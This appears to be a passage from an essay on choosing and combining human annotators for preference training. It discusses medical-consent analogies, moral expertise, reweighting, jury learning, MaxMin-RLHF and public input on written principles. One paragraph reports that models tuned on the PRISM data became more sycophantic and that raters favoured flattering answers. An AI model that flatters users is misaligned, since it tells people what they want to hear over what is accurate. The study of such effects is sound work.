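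The court left other questions to the profession, including which treatments are reasonable. The UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) concerned which alternative treatments a doctor has to mention. The judges imagined a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor considers four reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports ruling out the other six, the doctor need not mention them. The doctor must still explain the advantages and risks of all four reasonable treatments, and the patient's position determines which risks matter.

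These rules show that a single medical conversation can raise some questions for the profession to answer and others for the patient. But they are negligence rules about a doctor with a particular patient, so they don't determine whom developers should hire.

Patients also know things about their own lives that doctors don't. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024), Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues argue that people who share a value can still differ in what they mean by it, what would serve it and how highly they rank it. Two patients may both want "quality of life", but one may mean being free of pain and the other being able to work. A third may care more about living long enough to see a grandchild grow up.

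A representative pool may lack this knowledge. In an example from Arzberger and colleagues, an annotator under acute stress prefers a comforting answer to practical advice. The label doesn't record the stress, so the model learns to comfort people who wanted advice. Similarly, healthy people asked to imagine an illness aren't in the patient's position. Cancer patients have tended to accept harsh chemotherapy for a much smaller chance of benefit than healthy people say they would, and doctors and nurses have also been less willing than patients.

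González Barman and colleagues add that diverse groups can be better at finding facts. Primatologists, for example, used to explain social hierarchies mainly through the behaviour of males, and this bias became apparent only after more women entered the field. Annotators drawn from one profession may share a similar bias, even on questions within their expertise.

Coyne points out that diversity differs from representativeness, and diversity is what matters for discovering possible harms. If one person in 100 has a certain disability, a random pool of 40 people has a 67% chance of including nobody with it. A developer who wants to know how an answer could harm disabled people should recruit them deliberately.

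### Prejudice and the developer's own standards

A representative pool of annotators will include the public's prejudices along with its other views. González Barman and colleagues favour pluralism but would not let racist or sexist values guide the instructions to annotators. They suggest using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a boundary because many countries already accept it, at least officially. But Arzberger and colleagues note that critics consider the concept of human rights itself Western.

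Someone therefore has to choose the limits, and surveying more people won't settle where they should be. Published limits still have an advantage over an agreement test, because anyone can read them and object, whereas outsiders can't see which opinions caused applicants to fail a company's test.

Lack of knowledge is easier to deal with than prejudice. A developer can have experts explain the relevant facts to lay annotators before they judge, and then give the annotators' informed preferences full weight on questions of value.

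Developers may also reasonably want a standard other than average opinion. Coyne argues that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, so it can choose a formal or cheerful tone without consulting the public. When annotators only apply the company's judgement, the company is also clearly responsible for any harm. But a few designers then make decisions that affect everyone else, which is harder to defend on political questions than on tone.

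Coyne would let representatives of the public decide political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. But this example combines a question of fact with a question of policy. Representatives could reasonably decide whether a chatbot should discuss elections at all, while no panel should be able to overrule the evidence on who won.

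### Is there moral expertise?

Some people might be better than others at judging questions of value, in which case developers could hire them. *What Health Care Providers Know* (Groll, 2011) examines whether doctors are better at this than their patients. Groll discusses Horace Johnson, a 40-year-old man with a gangrenous toe who refuses an amputation, although he could die without it. If Johnson refuses because he thinks the operation won't work, he and his doctor have the same goal and disagree about the means, so medical evidence can show who is right. If he would rather die with ten toes than live with nine, they disagree about the goal, and medical evidence can't settle that disagreement.

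The bioethicist Robert Veatch argued that doctors seldom know what is best for a patient, because medical training doesn't teach them how to trade longer life against less suffering. Groll agrees that doctors have no special expertise in such trade-offs, but argues that they can still know what is best. A doctor can see, as any sensible person can, that it is a bad choice to die rather than lose a toe. The doctor may try to persuade the patient, but should not present this opinion as a medical finding.

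A medical degree doesn't make physicians' moral opinions worse, which is a good reason not to exclude them from judging questions of value. But the degree doesn't justify giving those opinions more weight than a sensible lay person's.

Moral philosophers have a better claim to expertise because they study moral questions for a living. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it. They widely agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems, and a smaller majority thought philosophers are also better at judging what is right. But philosophers are hardly neutral about the value of their own training, and the survey did not test their moral judgement.

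According to *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise*, the dominant view is that philosophers understand moral problems better than other people but are no better at judging them. The article calls this inconsistent because better understanding should, other things being equal, lead to better judgement. A sceptic can reply that philosophers test their theories against ordinary moral convictions, so they have no separate source of moral knowledge.

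Understanding ethics probably helps to some extent. A philosopher may notice that two labels rest on contradictory principles, or that an answer overlooks someone's interests. But developers have no agreed test for good moral judgement, whereas they do have one for knowledge of pharmacology. Even a genuine moral expert would only be supplying evidence, because being more likely to be right about how other people should live doesn't give the expert the authority to decide it for them.

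### A patient who wants to stop treatment

Suppose a woman had surgery for breast cancer two years ago and has since been taking hormone-blocking tablets, which her doctor prescribed as a five-year course. Her joints ache, she sleeps badly, and she asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking them.

With invented numbers, say that three more years of tablets would lower her risk of the cancer returning by 4 percentage points. Suppose she considers a recurrence as bad as losing ten good years of life. If she ignores everything else, continuing is better for her when

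$$0.04 \times 10 > 3d$$

where $d$ is the share of a good year that she feels she loses to the side effects each year. If $d$ is 0.1, the tablets cost her 0.3 good years and save 0.4, so she should continue. If $d$ is 0.2, they cost her 0.6 and she should stop. Two women with the same diagnosis and the same facts can therefore both be right to make opposite choices.

A physician is the right person to check the 4 points. If the chatbot wrongly said 1 point, the benefit would seem to be only 0.1 good years, and the first woman would stop against her own interests. But physicians who assume that every patient has a $d$ of 0.1 would reward answers that push the second woman to continue.

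A developer could divide the judgements as follows:

| Part of the question | Who should judge it |
|---|---|
| Do the tablets cause the aching, and is it dangerous to stop suddenly? | Physicians |
| How much does stopping raise the risk of recurrence? | Physicians |
| Which other treatments are medically reasonable? | Physicians |
| What are the side effects like to live with? | People who have taken the tablets |
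| Which risks would a patient want to know about? | People in her position, once physicians have listed the risks |
| Does the answer take her reasons seriously, or pressure her? | People in her position |
| Is the lower risk worth the side effects? | The woman herself |

Annotators can't answer the last question for her, only judge whether a chatbot's answer helps her decide. If 70% of women in her position would continue, a chatbot that tells everyone to continue gives the wrong advice to the other 30%.

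A good answer might begin with a question about why she wants to stop. If she believes two years of tablets work as well as five, she and her doctor disagree about the means, and accurate information could change her mind. If she understands the risk and would still choose more comfortable years, they disagree about the goal. Groll warns that a disagreement about goals can look like one about means. She and her doctor may both say they want her to be healthy, while she means free of pain and the doctor means free of cancer.

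It is harder to say whose judgement should decide how firmly the chatbot urges her to see her doctor before stopping. The right level of firmness depends partly on how dangerous stopping is, which physicians know, and partly on how cautious the company wants to be. Since the company is responsible if she comes to harm, it could reasonably require every answer to recommend seeing a doctor, even if most patients find the reminder unnecessary.

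Coyne recommends collecting such judgements separately, but acknowledges that someone must then decide how much each one counts. In this case, a serious error about the risk should probably rule out an answer, even a considerate one, because the woman can't make a sound choice from a false number.

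## What can correct a skewed annotator pool?

Dividing a question between physicians and patients helps only if the developer can find representative patients. People who sign up for annotation work are rarely a cross-section of any larger group, so the developer has to recruit differently or correct for the skew afterwards.

### Recruiting a representative sample

A quota sets how many annotators of a given age, gender or ethnicity a developer hires, so that the pool matches the target population on those traits. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including British and American samples matched to the census. Outside Britain and the United States, the researchers balanced only gender, where possible. The full sample skews White and Western.

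In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the raters returned two years later to evaluate a small Llama model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. They compared it with Meta's original and two other models without knowing which was which. They chose the pooled model's opening answer 28.5% of the time and the original's 22.0%, and rated conversations with the pooled model 4.3 points higher out of 100.

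This is weaker evidence for diverse recruitment than it looks. Kirk's team didn't train a comparison model on the same number of labels from a narrow pool, so any extra preference data might have worked as well. The pooled model also wrote longer answers, and controlling for length removed much of its advantage. The models tuned on PRISM were more sycophantic than the others, and participants tended to rate sycophantic answers higher, so training on a representative pool still passes on the weaknesses that most people share.

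Recruiting on a larger scale is difficult even for a company with money to spend. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, first had the polling firm YouGov survey 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For their training dataset, Community Alignment, they hired 3,603 annotators in the same countries through a data-labelling company. The company missed the targets they had set for age, gender, education and ethnicity by a wide margin.

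Zhang and colleagues explain that the company could usually invite the right people, but not all of them took part. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English because the instructions and the written explanations that auditors checked were in English. This probably kept out less educated people in countries where English isn't the main language. The project also removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks.

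The researchers ran a second round of hiring aimed at the missing groups, then selected 2,215 annotators balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, which left out nearly two-fifths of the pool. They gave up on balancing education, although it is one of the traits on which OpenAI's early tuned models had shifted most clearly.

### Giving people answers they can disagree about

Even a perfectly representative group of annotators can't choose an answer they are never shown. Zhang's team found that when language models wrote sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that reflected traditional values such as religion and family, and 30% contained one that put economic and physical security first. When the researchers asked a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

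They then tuned models to favour particular values. Models tuned on ordinary answers beat the originals on those values only about as often as chance, while models tuned on the diverse answers won about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment tests what a model can learn from labels, not what people would choose.

People may be happier with ordinary answers than the researchers suggest. They report that English answers from 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences, but that figure excludes every case in which someone picked Llama's default answer. Americans picked it 61% of the time and Indians 35%.

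### Reweighting the labels

If the pool already exists, a developer can count some labels more than others. A group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the pool, $\omega_g = p_g/q_g$. The reward model's loss becomes

$$L_\omega(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_{g(i)}\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

where $g(i)$ is the group of the annotator who supplied label $i$. In the invented screening example, group A is 35% of the population but 62% of the pool, so its labels get a weight of about 0.57. Group B's labels get about 1.70. Answer X then wins 47.5% of the weighted comparisons instead of 61%, exactly as it would in the whole population.

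The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on a few people. Survey researchers measure the loss with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i \omega_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2}$$

In the example, the effective sample size is 77% of the actual number of labels, so 1,000 weighted labels are about as informative as 770 unweighted ones. If group B were only 5% of the pool, the effective sample size would be about 12% of the actual number. If nobody from group B had passed the test, there would be no labels from that group to weight.

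Reweighting also assumes that the members of group B who passed resemble those who failed, which an agreement test makes unlikely. Suppose the 20% who passed prefer X half the time and the 80% who failed prefer it only 25% of the time. Group B's overall figure is still 30%. X then wins 68.5% of comparisons in the pool, and reweighting lowers this only to 60.5%, while the true figure is 47.5%. A developer could detect the problem by paying a random sample of rejected applicants to label a few hundred comparisons.

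The developer also has to know which group each annotator belongs to. Weighting by age and gender won't correct a difference that is unrelated to either, as strictness about harm may be. Finer groups can help, but each contains fewer people. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that a model can match a population's overall preferences while making large errors about the groups within it. In their example, half of a population prefers an option 80% of the time and the other half prefers it 20% of the time. A model that reverses the two groups' preferences still matches the overall 50%.

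Some annotators also do far more work than others. The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so ordinary training on the whole dataset would give the busiest annotator nearly ten times as much influence as the median one. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* suggest weighting people equally or by group, though this makes the estimates noisier.

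### Splitting the task

Reweighting a pool of pharmacists can't turn them into patients. A developer can instead have experts check facts and craft while a representative pool judges contested values. One simple way to combine their judgements is

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{public}}(x,y)-\lambda\,e(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{public}}$ is a reward model trained on the representative pool's preferences, $e$ is the probability of a serious error, estimated from the experts' labels, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for error. At $\lambda = 10$, an answer that the public prefers by 70% to 30% loses its reward lead of 0.85 if it is 8.5 percentage points more likely than the other answer to contain a serious error. Nobody's expertise determines the right $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ sets how much public approval a given risk of error should outweigh.

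Someone must also decide which questions go to the experts. Sahoo and colleagues want an "objective floor" that every answer has to meet, with room for different values only above it. They acknowledge that this floor would rule out many preferences people actually have. Whoever writes it has a great deal of power, because they can remove a contested value from public judgement by calling it objective.

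The line can be hard to draw even in good faith. "Is it safe to drink wine after taking paracetamol?" sounds like a question for a pharmacist, but "safe" includes a judgement about acceptable risk. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from history. Some people date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A developer would naturally send this question to a historian, who might accept both dates but would have to choose one if the label allowed only one winner.

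Explaining the evidence to lay people and seeing which disagreements remain could help show where to draw the line. But some people may refuse to accept the evidence, so the developer would still have to decide.

### Modelling annotators separately

A developer can also keep annotators' preferences separate and decide later how to combine them. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each individual annotator would label an online comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom half are women. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts their verdicts and takes the median. When content moderators composed their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

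Jury learning makes explicit whose judgement counts, and a developer can change that choice without collecting new labels. But the jurors' verdicts are predictions, which may be poor for people who labelled few examples. The system also can't draw jurors from a group that screening has excluded.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which doesn't require data on who gave each label. It estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Suppose half of all people rate one answer 10 and the other half rate it 0, while everyone rates a second answer 5. Both average 5. The divisive answer wins about half the time against an answer that everyone rates 3, and about half the time against one that everyone rates 7. The second answer usually beats the one rated 3 and loses to the one rated 7. These patterns let the method give the divisive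 answer a wider range.

A developer can then favour answers whose low scores aren't too low. When the researchers tried this on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, using prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, the reward model preferred the harmful answer about half as often. The method can detect that people disagree, but it can't identify who holds which view.

#### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

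*MaxMin-RLHF* goes further and chooses the policy that does best for whichever group it serves worst:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the developer doesn't know the groups, the algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators and repeats both steps.

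The main experiments used GPT-4 in place of human annotators. When two groups with different preferences were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing. A language model tuned on the unbalanced data beat its starting model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With MaxMin, the win rates were 57.5% and 60%. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, on only 50 prompts, so the results are weak evidence about real people.

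MaxMin can make everyone except the worst-off group much worse off. Among the earlier users, 60% value the cautious answer about wine at 0.6 and the permissive one at 0.4, while the other 40% value them at 0 and 1. If the model gives the cautious answer with probability $p$, the first group gets $0.4+0.2p$ on average and the second gets $1-p$. Ignoring the drift penalty, MaxMin picks $p=0.5$, where both groups get 0.5. Always giving the permissive answer would give them 0.4 and 1. Compared with that, MaxMin raises the first group's value by 0.1 but halves the second group's, and the average across all users falls from 0.64 to 0.5.

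MaxMin also requires comparing groups on a common scale, which preference labels don't provide. Adding the same amount to all of one group's rewards doesn't change its predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off. If both of the first group's values were 0.2 higher, MaxMin would give the cautious answer a third of the time instead of half, even though nobody's preference between the two answers had changed. The developer has to choose the scale, and that choice determines how much each group's dissatisfaction counts.

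Small groups are a further problem because each reward model learns from its own group's labels. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that MaxMin served a minority group badly when the group made up less than roughly 20% of the data. Screening can easily push a group below that share. A group that is 10% of the population but passes a test a third as often as everyone else makes up less than 4% of the pool.

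Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning a set of features, such as clarity or brevity, from all annotators' labels, and using each group's own labels only to estimate how much that group cares about each feature. This improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin. The method helps most when groups want similar things in different proportions, and least when a minority cares about something that doesn't show up in anyone else's labels.

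#### Is it worth the trouble?

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), methods such as MaxMin make the rule for combining preferences more explicit than ordinary RLHF does, though some of this work isn't yet settled practice. *MPO* (2025) lists practical drawbacks, including the need to train several reward models and less stable tuning. Simpler mixtures can also help. In *PrefMoE* (2026), Yuan, Wang and colleagues got better average results on simulated robot tasks by blending several reward models than by fitting one to conflicting labels, although no method did best on every task.

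A developer can avoid combining preferences by giving each user a personalised model. Kirk's team did this for the returning PRISM participants, who rated their own models only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled model. Most of the benefit came from the shared data. This is encouraging for developers who can afford only one model, but personalisation could help more on contested questions than this average over everyday conversations suggests.

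Modelling people separately doesn't help much if the developer keeps only one answer per prompt. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so keeping only the winner would discard an answer that most people accepted. Chua and colleagues argue that neither diverse recruitment nor MaxMin is enough to prevent this.

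The argument is reasonable, but the 79% figure does little to support it. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. So the figure isn't evidence that the extra answers reflect distinct cultural views, though some of the participants' written explanations are. An ordinary reward model also scores the runner-up instead of discarding it, so the damage comes only when tuning magnifies a small gap between the two answers' scores. Keeping every rating at least preserves the size of that gap, and Ali and colleagues found that it reduced toxicity more than a majority vote did.

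### Replacing annotators with written principles

Developers can have a language model make many of the comparisons instead of people. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) wrote a short list of principles and had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers according to a principle picked at random from the list. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness.

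Someone or something still has to interpret the principles. If one favours avoiding harm and another favours respecting the user's choices, the labelling model determines which matters more for the question about wine. How it weighs them depends on its training, including earlier annotators' labels. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* that AI judges inherit the biases of the narrow human data behind them.

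A model can also stand in for missing annotators. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it rank the four models on that person's behalf. Combined across all participants, its rankings were very close to the human ones. But it identified a person's favourite model only 40% of the time when it read their conversations and 32% when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated annotators may be good enough to compare models, but they are a poor way to find out what an absent group wants.

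Naseem and colleagues had three models rate the safety of prompts from the perspectives of people of different genders, races, ages and education levels. The ratings hardly changed with the perspective, which they count as a success. But if real groups differ in what they consider safe, as Naseem and colleagues argue, the models could equally have ignored the assigned perspectives. The benchmark has no new human ratings that could settle this.

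#### Public input on the principles

If written principles replace annotators, the public can help write them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness.

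The researchers still made many decisions themselves. They removed some proposals, merged similar ones and rewrote others to suit the training method. They also chose proposals that groups with different opinions agreed on, which excluded most of the divisive ones. This is a sensible way to write a document many people can accept, but it leaves the most contested questions to the developer and the model.

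OpenAI used public input to check rules it had already written. *Collective alignment* (2025) asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers, then compared their choices with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The choices broadly agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. The company decided which changes to make, so in Coyne's terms the participants supplied evidence but had no authority.

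### Keeping records

Most of these remedies need information that a standard preference label leaves out.

| Remedy | Records it needs |
|---|---|
| Quotas | The target shares, and how many people the developer invited, accepted and kept |
| Reweighting | Each annotator's group, and some labels from rejected applicants |
| Splitting the task | Separate labels for accuracy and preference, and the rule for deciding who judges what |
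| Jury learning and MaxMin | A pseudonym on every label, and enough labels from each person |
| AI feedback | The principles, the model that applied them, and human labels to check it against |

PRISM links every rating to a pseudonym and a detailed profile. Community Alignment does something similar on a larger scale. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. Anthropic's early public dataset doesn't identify which annotator gave which label. Distributional preference learning can still use such data, and *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) tries to infer people's different goals without knowing their identities, but neither approach can show who was missing from the pool.

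Developers must also state whom the pool should represent. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on representing diverse preferences and related subjects. Only 29 specified both how a model should handle disagreement and which real population's answers it should match.

Casper and colleagues asked companies to disclose how they select annotators, but suppliers' contracts can make this difficult. Lambert writes in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that contracts often restrict the release of data and that few open models come with both their human preference data and the method used to collect it. In a typical contract worth about $500,000, the buyer discards much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. The discarded labels could show how the buyer's idea of good work affected which annotators stayed and what they preferred. OpenAI published its full instructions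 to InstructGPT's annotators and later deleted them, but Lambert has put a recovered copy online.

Detailed records could reveal who the annotators are. Only one of the 19 people who answered InstructGPT's survey was aged 55 to 64, so that person's age and nationality together might identify them to a colleague. To reduce this risk, a company can publish totals for large groups and show the individual labels only to auditors.
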